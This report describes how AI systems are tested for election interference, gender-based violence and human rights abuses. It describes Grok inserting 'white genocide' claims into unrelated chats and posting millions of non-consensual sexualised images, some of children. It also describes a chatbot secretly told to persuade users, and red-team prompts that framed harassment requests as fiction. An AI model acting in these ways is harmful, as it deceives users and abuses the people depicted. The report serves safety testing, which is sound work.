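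A label disclosing that an ad uses AI can still leave viewers misled about what a candidate said. One ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Viewers would learn from a label on such an ad that the pictures are synthetic, but not that Talarico never said the words. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who studies campaign advertising, says that voters may recognise an ad as AI and still absorb its false claims. A tester should therefore record separately whether an ad has a label and whether it attributes invented words to a real person.

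Public opinion is only a rough guide to what should count as interference. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 95% of likely voters rejected AI videos of an opponent saying something they never said. But 84% also rejected an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Using such a voice may be distasteful, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what the candidate thinks if the candidate approved the script.

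Accurate but one-sided persuasion is normal campaigning and should not count as interference. For example, PolitiFact (2026) found that a Paxton ad about Talarico's remark on "a giant welcome mat" at the border left out the rest of his remarks. This is unfair, but it needs no AI, viewers know that campaigns take sides, and Talarico can publish his full remarks.

The answer changes if the persuader is hidden. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A user who asks a chatbot about sinuses has no reason to expect political advocacy. If a company had secretly ordered such advocacy, even accurate arguments would be a problem, because the user would mistake a campaign for neutral advice.

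More than 30 US states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws most often require a label, though some ban certain material. No federal rule requires a label. An ad can therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another, so testers who report an output as illegal have to name the jurisdiction.

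### The free-expression objection

Political speech has an unusually strong claim to protection, and much of it is exaggerated or rude. Critics of this harm category fear that a company required to prevent interference will block anything that mentions an election, including parody and well-founded complaints. Someone also has to decide what is false, and a government with that power may use it to protect itself. The fear has some basis. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. In July 2025 the Trump administration cited free speech when it called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework.

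Several of the six harms can be identified without judging political opinions, which partly answers the objection. An official can correct a false polling date without taking a view on any policy. Impersonation is nearly as clear, because whether a candidate said something is a matter of fact. The answer is weaker for trust in results, since allegations of fraud are occasionally true. Testers can treat only invented evidence, such as fake footage, as harmful and exclude requests to argue that a vote count was wrong.

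Intimidation also takes away some freedom of expression, as when a threat leads a poll worker to resign or a candidate to stop holding meetings. Labeling content is milder than removing it, but a label can spoil a joke, and some people object to any government order that dictates what a political ad must include.

The objection is useful in test design. Suppose testers write 50 requests for a false notice about election day and 50 for cartoons mocking the queues at polling stations. A model that refuses all 100 has an attack success rate of zero, but it has also refused 50 lawful requests. Reporting the refusal rate for each set makes this over-blocking visible. The choice of testers also matters, because a team whose members all vote the same way may classify the other side's satire as harmful. Including testers with different politics and publishing the criteria would reduce that risk.

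### Testing answers to voters' questions

*Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024) reports an independent test of five leading AI models on questions about voting. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had more than 40 election officials and other experts rate the answers. A majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate and more than a third harmful or incomplete. One model wrongly told Californians that they could vote by text message. In a later test, the group found errors in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones.

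Using officials as judges was a strength, but the 2024 testers reached the models through a programming interface, and some developers objected that ordinary users see a different product. Many chatbots now also search the web before answering. The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a voter would get today.

Developers also run their own election tests, and Anthropic described its method in 2024. It worked with outside specialists, including Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, to choose areas such as election administration, even-handedness between parties, and attempts to target voters or create disinformation. The experts then tested the models in those areas. Anthropic separated outdated or wrong answers to honest questions from deliberate misuse. Testing for wrong answers requires the questions ordinary voters ask, while testing for misuse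 requires the kinds of requests made by people trying to cause harm.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models looked for current information when users asked who was running in the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 accuracy results, because Anthropic counted searches, which can still lead to wrong answers, while the experts judged the answers themselves.

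For fake images and recordings, OpenAI relies partly on provenance markers, which record where a file came from. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI acknowledges that these markers are not a complete solution and that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms. OpenAI can test whether a new picture has a marker, but whether the marker remains after people copy and repost the picture depends on the platforms.

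### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Researchers have studied targeted persuasion more rigorously than any of the other five harms. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, reports three experiments in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Instructions and additional training increased persuasiveness more than larger model size or personal details about the listener did, which weakens the common assumption that the main danger is a message tailored to each voter. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which gives testers a reason to check accuracy and persuasion together.

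In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues measured how conversations with a chatbot changed voters' support for actual candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points.

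In both studies, people took part in a conversation that the researchers had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks:

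- One group used an unmodified chatbot.
- For another, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The last group used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions in a group vary). The one open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as a hypothetical vote. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the hidden campaign, whose margin of error included zero.

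The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a message reaches and how much it moves each of them:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those conversations, dividing 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each person reached. Low reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The other factor of five arises because the hidden arguments were weaker even for people who saw them. They were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

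Reach was low. After five weeks, few people had seen the arguments, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group still never saw basic income mentioned. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

The study's result is a low estimate in one respect, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and a determined company could train a model to persuade. It is a high estimate in other respects, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Real political conversations with chatbots also seem rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations from late September 2026, in which about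 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Even so, they caution that a small effect could matter in a close election.

A laboratory score for persuasiveness therefore needs an accompanying estimate of how many people the system would reach. Auditors can help detect hidden instructions by asking a chatbot the same questions at intervals and checking whether its answers shift politically. None of these experiments measured how anyone voted.

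### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms produced much better evidence of how campaigns use AI than of how it affects voters. To find ads made at least partly with AI, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, followed news reports, searched for AI labels and had its staff watch for synthetic images. The first two rows below come from its September report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and Rogelberg and Greenwood reported the October figures. The November total comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

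| Date in 2026 | Ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

Wesleyan counted less than $50,000 in spending in the 2024 campaign, and Deck puts the increase at more than 3,000 times. The multiple is so large mostly because the starting figure was close to zero. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%.

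Wesleyan considers its totals an undercount, since many uses of AI leave no visible trace. The Texas Tribune (2026) looked for AI in ads before the Texas primaries. It found that detection tools make mistakes, and it also relied on clues such as an oddly folded flag. The measured share of unlabelled ads may also be too low, because searching for labels easily finds labelled ads, while a reporter or researcher has to notice an unlabelled one. In September, unlabelled ads were 69% of the total but accounted for 78% of the spending.

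These counts include both ads that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake and the invented Talarico monologue, so they don't measure interference. A missing label isn't always illegal. To measure impersonation, a researcher would have to go through the 220 ads and pick out those that attribute invented words to a real person.

After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans, the main users of such ads, had suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. That makes it hard to argue that the ads decided the election, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because we can't observe the same election without them. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, or the fakes might have brought him sympathy.

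Evidence on trust is equally indirect. Ridout worries that voters will decide to believe nothing. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 Marist University poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll recorded expectations before most of the ads had appeared, so it can't show that the ads made people more distrustful.

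Turnout is easier to study than vote choice, because US public records show who voted but not for whom. A campaign could send an AI-generated ad to randomly chosen households and compare their turnout with that of other households. Running the same experiment with a false polling date would be unethical, so researchers have to wait for a real incident, find out who received the false message, and compare their turnout with that of similar voters who did not receive it.

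## Making gender-based violence testable

Testers can rarely check outputs for gender-based violence against a correct answer, as they can with a polling date, because an image file does not show whether the person in it consented. They therefore have to write down whom the abuse targets, what the system does and whose consent is missing.

Technology-facilitated gender-based violence is abuse that targets people because of their gender and is committed or worsened through digital tools. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas et al., 2025), a playbook written for UNESCO, uses a similar definition but limits it to women and girls.

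The narrower definition reflects who is harmed most. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites linked to sexual deepfakes for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated image online at the time of the search. Others appeared on pages that showed their portrait beside an undressing app, or only in leftover search records of pages that may never have held an image. The four men are a reason to keep the wider definition, even if most test cases involve women.

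### Forms of abuse that AI changes

Doxxing means publishing private details such as a home address, and sextortion means threatening to release sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The last column of the table below gives the closest entries in NIST's 2024 profile.

| Form | What AI changes | What a tester can observe | Closest NIST risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | An ordinary photograph is enough for a convincing fake | Whether the system undresses or sexualises a recognisable person | Abusive content; data privacy |
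| Harassment at scale | One person can write in many voices and languages | How many usable messages it writes, and how much human work remains | Hateful content; information integrity |
| Stalking and doxxing | A chatbot can combine scattered details | Whether it works out where an invented person lives | Data privacy; information security |
| Sextortion | The blackmailer no longer needs a real intimate picture | Whether it makes the picture or writes the threats | Abusive content; dangerous content |
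| False life histories | Invented reports and posts can support one another | Whether it gives a named woman a discreditable past | Information integrity |
| Biased or unsafe answers to victims | Victims may ask a chatbot before they ask a person | Whether it blames the user or overlooks danger | Bias; human-AI configuration |

These six forms fall under seven of NIST's twelve risks. A test for abusive content alone would cover only two of the rows.

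One abuser can also use several forms of abuse against the same woman, as in the case of the county board candidate. A former partner might find a woman's new address, threaten her from invented accounts and then send a fake picture of her to her employer. Testers should include at least one scenario that follows a single target through all three steps, because a system may refuse to make the picture but help with the other two.

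Online abuse often silences the women it targets. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a UNESCO survey of 901 women journalists in 125 countries, in which 73% had experienced online violence. Some had begun to censor themselves or had left online spaces. UNESCO published the survey in 2021, before chatbots and image generators were widely available, so it can't measure what AI has added to the problem. In a paper for UN Women, *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls*, Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025) argue that the abuse has since grown in scale, speed and severity.

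### Testing the answers that victims receive

For most of these forms, the tester plays an abuser. Testing how a chatbot answers victims needs someone to play a person in danger and an expert to judge the advice. A chatbot might correctly explain how to remove a tracking app from a phone without warning that the partner who installed it will notice it is gone.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts assess answers from two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two models built for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. In studies the paper cites, more than 85% of US domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients who experienced technology-facilitated abuse.

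Each model answered once, under instructions that emphasised the survivor's safety. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it probably shows the models at their best. A frightened person may not mention the danger until the fifth message, and won't usually tell the chatbot to put safety first. The two general-purpose models are also well behind those of late 2026.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026) examines how AI responds in different languages to coercive control, a pattern of domination by a partner. A developer can run a simple version of this test by translating one question faithfully and asking specialists whether the answers would keep the person equally safe.

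### UNESCO's demonstrations in 2023

Chowdhury and Lakshmi, in *Your opinion doesn’t matter, anyway*, provided an early set of tests for UNESCO in 2023. Rumman Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that specialises in red-teaming. The tester took the role of an attacker and tried both open and closed models. The Communication Initiative's *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI*, a summary of the report, describes three results:

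- models wrote templates for harassing messages;
- they invented convincing false pasts, which the report calls "synthetic histories";
- they altered pictures to show people in scenes they had not agreed to.

Fabricated histories were the least familiar danger. Harassment and faked pictures already existed, but to fabricate a history, a forger once had to write each false report by hand and keep the details consistent.

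The report describes its outlook as speculative but realistic. Its demonstrations showed that models available in 2023 could do these things, but not how often a model would comply or how much time an attacker would save compared with older tools. A success rate from 2023 would be of little use now, but the scenarios still make good test cases.

Chowdhury and Lakshmi also found that most apps meant to keep women safe online leave victims to protect themselves. They recommended looking for protections that don't remove women from public life. Testers can therefore fail a chatbot if its main advice to a harassed woman is to close her accounts, because that gives the harasser what he wanted.

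### The exercise behind the 2025 playbook

To mark the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women, UNESCO and Humane Intelligence later asked senior diplomats and UNESCO staff to test generative AI. The UN (2025) dates UNESCO's first red-teaming exercise on gender-based violence to 2024. Participants used a Humane Intelligence platform that kept their names and the model's identity confidential. The playbook grew out of this work and illustrates two kinds of task.

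One task tests for unintended bias. The participant plays a teacher, asks the model to assess a pupil, then changes the pupil's name and gender and compares the answers. In the playbook's example, David and Chineme had identical marks and habits, but the model predicted that David would "excel further" in mathematics and that Chineme's progress would depend on opportunities to build confidence.

The example is weak evidence of gender bias. Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the two pupils differ in apparent origin as well as gender. A model can also word its answers to the same request differently. A better test would use 100 pairs of names that differ only in gender and ask raters who can't see the names which assessment in each pair is more encouraging. If they chose the boy's assessment in about 50 pairs, there would be no sign of bias, but 70 would be unlikely to be due to chance. An unfair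 school report is also discrimination rather than violence, so testers should report such results separately.

In the other task, participants test for deliberate abuse. They ask for insulting material about a journalist, in more than one language, and present the request as fiction. In the playbook's example, the model supplied material that a harasser could spread through fake accounts to make one person's grudge look like a widespread reaction. Participants then change the journalist's gender to see whether the model produces worse abuse about women.

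That comparison should not replace the attack success rate. A model that complies with 30 of 100 requests about women and 30 of 100 about men shows no gender gap, but it still produces abuse in 30% of attempts.

The playbook does not give the number of participants, attempts or harmful answers. Because the model is anonymous, outsiders can't repeat the exercise or check whether the developer fixed anything. Diplomats may also miss abuse that a survivor or a specialist would recognise. The exercise is therefore better evidence that people without technical training can take part in red-teaming than of how dangerous any model was. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that one biased answer does not show that a whole system is flawed, and advise organisers to check whether the problem would arise in everyday use.

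Their procedure has seven main steps:

1. Form a group of subject experts, facilitators, technical evaluators and senior leaders. The model's developers may help but should not control the process.
2. Recruit a few experts to test a narrow harm, or a larger public group to look for a diffuse one.
3. Decide whether to meet in person, online or both, and bring in an outside organisation if the budget allows.
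4. Choose a specific question and define good and bad outcomes before testing.
5. Prepare requests that participants can vary.
6. Check every flagged answer, remove the mistaken ones and calculate the share of attempts that revealed a problem.
7. Report the findings to the developer and to policymakers, and check after six months or a year what has changed.

### Grok's image editing in early 2026

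A much larger case arose when Grok began editing photographs on request on X, xAI's social media platform. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

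The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, estimated how many of Grok's images on X were sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's sample figures.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
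| Method | Two AI models sorted the images, and staff checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. The Center included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, while the Times made a cautious estimate for women only. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

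Neither organisation could measure consent. Some users edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did, so the totals are counts of sexualised images, not of victims. They still show abuse on an unusual scale. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. The following week it barred requests through Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

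Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X first responded publicly by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. It also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

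NIST had already listed such images as a harm in 2024, and UNESCO's tester had altered pictures of people in 2023. X still introduced its main restrictions only after millions of images and a public outcry. The episode shows that publishing a harm category doesn't by itself produce a safeguard. It doesn't establish whether xAI never tested for the harm or tested for it and released the feature anyway, and one company's failure is little evidence of whether such lists have influenced others.

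The Grok case also shows how a narrow definition fails. A tester who looked only for nudity might have approved many of the bikini pictures, and a rule about bikinis still allowed leotards. Asking whether the system sexualises a real person without their consent would have covered all three. Testing the model alone would also have missed an unusual feature of Grok, that it posted the results publicly beneath the victim's own photograph.

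### Laws on nudification and intimate images

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on "nudification" systems to the EU's AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and that the Council and Parliament added it during negotiations.

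The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to the making of that material. A parallel ban covers sexual abuse material involving children. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the rules:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
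- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct known misuse.

An organisation or person using the system breaks the rules only if their purpose is to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers.

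Many of Grok's pictures may fall outside this wording, because a woman in a bikini is not necessarily showing intimate parts or taking part in a sexual act. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines may settle which pictures the wording covers.

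Supporters value the ban because it applies before a picture exists. In Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the law, says that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong process. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover both the pages that advertise undressing apps and the misuse of models that anyone can download and alter.

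US and UK rules put more weight on what happens after someone makes an image. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Shultz and colleagues note that both countries now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

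### Why testers may break the law

The EU's condition about reproducible outcomes makes testing almost unavoidable, since a provider can hardly know what its system will reproduce without trying it. The tests also have to be large. If a system produces a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 200 attempts has about an 82% chance of finding none, but a million such requests from the public would produce around 1,000 images.

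However, testers produce illegal images themselves when they succeed in making a system generate them. The problem is most serious for sexual images of children, because in most countries making or keeping one can be a crime regardless of motive. The EU's ban allows an exception where national law recognises a defence for people who acted with a legal right to do so, so the same test may be lawful in one member state and criminal in another.

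For adults, the main question is consent. A researcher who uploads a stranger's photograph to test whether an app will undress her does the same thing to her as the app's customers do, even if nobody else sees the result. In England and Wales, the request alone may be an offence. The AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, but that exemption does not protect researchers from criminal law.

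The UK government proposed a way round this in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Specialists could then test for the actual harm under agreed rules for security and deletion. The scheme would not help journalists or small women's groups without authorisation, so the public would depend on the authorised testers to publish their findings.

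### Lawful substitutes and what they miss

Testers without special permission can use proxy tests, which measure something lawful that should predict the illegal result. They need legal advice first, because the rules differ between countries.

- **Consenting adults.** Volunteers agree in writing to the use of their photographs and to the specific images that may result. The tester can then tell the system that the person has not consented and see whether it refuses. The EU's ban on adult material does not cover images made with explicit consent.
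- **Invented adults.** Testers use faces that belong to nobody. This protects real people, but a system may treat an unknown face differently from a famous one.
- **Refusal tests.** The developer records whether the system accepts a request and stops it before it makes a picture. These tests should also use volunteers or invented adults.
- **Harmless edits.** Testers ask the system to replace a coat with a suit and judge whether the face and body remain convincing. Success shows that the system has much of the skill that an abuser needs.
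- **Separate abilities.** A developer checks whether a model can produce adult sexual content and realistic children, without ever combining them. If it can do both, the developer should assume that the combination is possible and remove one of the abilities.

The same approach works for text. Testers can create a fictional woman, scatter details about her across a closed set of web pages, and ask an AI agent to find her home address. No real person is at risk, and the testers know the right address, so they can score the result exactly.

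Each substitute leaves something untested. Harmless edits measure a system's editing skill but not its safeguards, so a system with excellent filters and one with none could get the same score. Refusal tests don't show whether a system would eventually produce the image, because it may accept a request and then block the picture with a later filter, or refuse the first request and comply after the tenth. Tests with volunteers, who are adults and know about the test, can't show how a system treats a photograph of a 15-year-old who looks older. Conger and colleagues found both celebrities and apparently ordinary users among the people targeted with Grok, and a filter that recognises only famous faces would protect only the celebrities.

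Proxies also reflect their designers' idea of what is sexual or humiliating. Some of Grok's pictures showed women drenched in fluids or holding suggestive props, which a test for nudity would not flag. In some communities, a fake picture of a woman without her headscarf could put her in danger, but most image filters would allow it. Specialists from the affected communities can add such cases before testing begins.

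After release, developers can use complaints to check the proxy tests. If a system passed every test but its developer receives 50 credible reports in a month of photographs altered to make people appear undressed, the developer should trust the reports and change the tests. Few complaints would be much weaker evidence of safety than these reports are of harm, because many victims never learn that a picture exists.

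## Assessing repression and human rights abuses

Repression often relies on accurate output, which is harder to recognise as harmful than a false polling date or a faked nude picture. If police ask a language model to summarise posts about a planned demonstration, they can use a good summary to redirect traffic or to find and arrest the organisers. Testers therefore need to know who will use the system and what power that user has over other people.

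NIST did not define repression, but a workable definition is the use of state power to silence, watch or punish people for their opinions or lawful political activity. Human rights abuse is broader and includes, for example, a benefits office wrongly rejecting disabled applicants more often than others, even if nobody there wants to silence them.

### How rights differ from other harm categories

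Human rights come from law, mostly treaties between states, whereas a standards body can choose its own harm categories. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) refer companies to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main treaties based on it, and core labour standards. The Principles are not binding, but the UN expects every company to respect all these rights, even where national law does not protect them.

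Rights also have identifiable holders. If police jail a blogger for criticising the mayor, she can demand that they release her, explain their actions and repair the damage, whereas no particular person can claim compensation for a general decline in public trust. The UN therefore expects companies to prevent abuses and to remedy those they cause or contribute to. Its 2012 guide to the Principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, adds that a benefit in one area can't cancel out an abuse in another. A developer that gives free software to schools is still responsible for its part in the blogger's arrest.

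What a company should do about a human rights abuse depends on whether it caused the abuse, contributed to it, or is only linked to it through a customer or supplier. The UN's examples of alleged contribution include an internet company that gives user data to a government, which then traces and prosecutes dissidents. A company that is only linked to the abuse does not have to provide a remedy itself, but it should use whatever influence it has over that customer or supplier.

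### Severity instead of expected cost

Risk managers often rank harms by multiplying probability by cost. The Guiding Principles rank them by severity, which has three parts:

- scale: how grave the harm is;
- scope: how many people it affects;
- irremediability: how far it is impossible to restore people to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one.

Any one of these criteria can be enough to make a harm severe. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore what the person lost. A company can still consider probability when deciding which possible harms to address first, but the United Nations says that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

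Suppose a city rents a language model, which the benefits office uses to sort applications and the police use to summarise public posts before demonstrations. The figures below are invented.

| | Late benefit payments | Wrongful detention of a protest organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 50% | 2% |
| People directly affected | 10,000 | 1 |
| Cost per person | €30 in bank charges | €60,000 in compensation |
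| Probability × total cost | €150,000 | €1,200 |
| Scale | Minor for most people | Six months in jail |
| Can a remedy restore the person? | Mostly, by refunding the charges | No |

The late payments carry 125 times the expected harm of the detention, but the detention ranks first by severity because the organiser can never get those six months back. The city still has to deal with the late payments, which affect many people and may leave some families without food.

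Under expected cost, the ranking depends on the price assigned to six months in jail. A defender of the method could argue that €60,000 is the wrong price, and the detention would outrank the late payments if the city valued it at more than €7.5 million. But nobody knows how to set that price. The severity test doesn't require one, though it has no formula for weighing a grave harm to one person against a modest harm to thousands, so careful assessors can disagree in closer cases than this one.

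### What the model produces and what the deployer does

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as the city in this example. Some abuses are visible in the model's output, while others depend on the deployer's decisions.

| Harm | What testers can find in the model's output | What depends on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and targeting of dissidents | The model guesses who wrote an anonymous post, or labels peaceful critics as threats | Whose posts the police collect, and whom they question or arrest |
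| Censorship | The model refuses lawful political questions, or marks criticism as forbidden content | Which posts an authority orders removed, and whether it punishes the writers |
| Discriminatory decisions | The model scores equally qualified people differently by origin, sex or disability | What score leads to rejection, and which neighbourhoods officials investigate |
| Loss of due process | The model invents reasons for a decision or misstates the evidence | Whether officials tell people about the decision, check it and allow an appeal |

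Red-teaming the model covers only the middle column. Even there, a refusal may offer little protection, because many requests that serve repression look ordinary. A police officer might ask which accounts are most influential in a discussion, as might a journalist or an advertising agency. Testers would have no flaw to report if the model answered all three correctly, although the officer, unlike the other two, has the power to arrest people.

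The deployer can also turn a small error into an abuse. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025) gives the example of asylum authorities that use language analysis to help establish where an applicant comes from. If the system misjudges a dialect and the official doesn't correct it, the applicant may lose the right to asylum. Testers can measure the system's error rate in advance, but not how often officials will accept its errors.

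Testers can assess some of the deployer's conduct by using the city's actual instructions and documents and by watching officials work with deliberately wrong summaries. After release, the useful evidence is in records of what the police searched for, whom they stopped, and how many appeals succeeded. The model's developer rarely sees any of this, but it can forbid certain uses in its contract, demand audits, and withdraw access.

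Withdrawing access can also harm people. The United Nations advises a company that can't stop a customer's abuse to consider ending the relationship, after assessing how that would affect people's rights. If the developer cut off the whole city, benefit claimants might suffer for what the police had done. Cutting off only the police would be better, if the contract allows it.

### An impact assessment under HUDERIA

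A human rights impact assessment can cover both the model and its use. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has developed a method called HUDERIA. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and both companies and public bodies can use it. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the method with its first set of supporting materials. Neither the method nor the materials are legally binding.

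The work starts with an analysis of the system's context. In the city's case, a team with technical and legal expertise would write down what the police want the summaries for, where the posts come from, and who could be affected. It would then look for risk factors in the setting (such as a history of biased policing), the system's design, and how officers will use it.

Next, the team lists the possible effects on particular rights. It can use the taxonomy from B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office that applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. The taxonomy sorts the risks of generative AI by the right they threaten, including privacy, freedom of expression and the right to take part in public affairs. This makes the city's team less likely to consider only privacy, and it may notice that some people will stay away from demonstrations because they expect the police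 to be reading their posts. The taxonomy doesn't rank these effects, so the team can use HUDERIA to rank them by scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

The team then decides how much further work the system needs. HUDERIA includes "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system. Here the team might ask whether the police could plan for a demonstration just as well by telephoning the organisers, whether the posts are representative of the people who will attend, and whether another department could later use the summaries for something else. A red team that receives a finished model seldom has the chance to ask such questions.

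This is also where HUDERIA is weaker than the UN's test, because a team may skip the remaining steps if the effects it has found are insignificant or unlikely. A busy police department might consider wrongful detention unlikely if the chance were 2%, but the UN would not accept that as a sufficient reason to set the risk aside.

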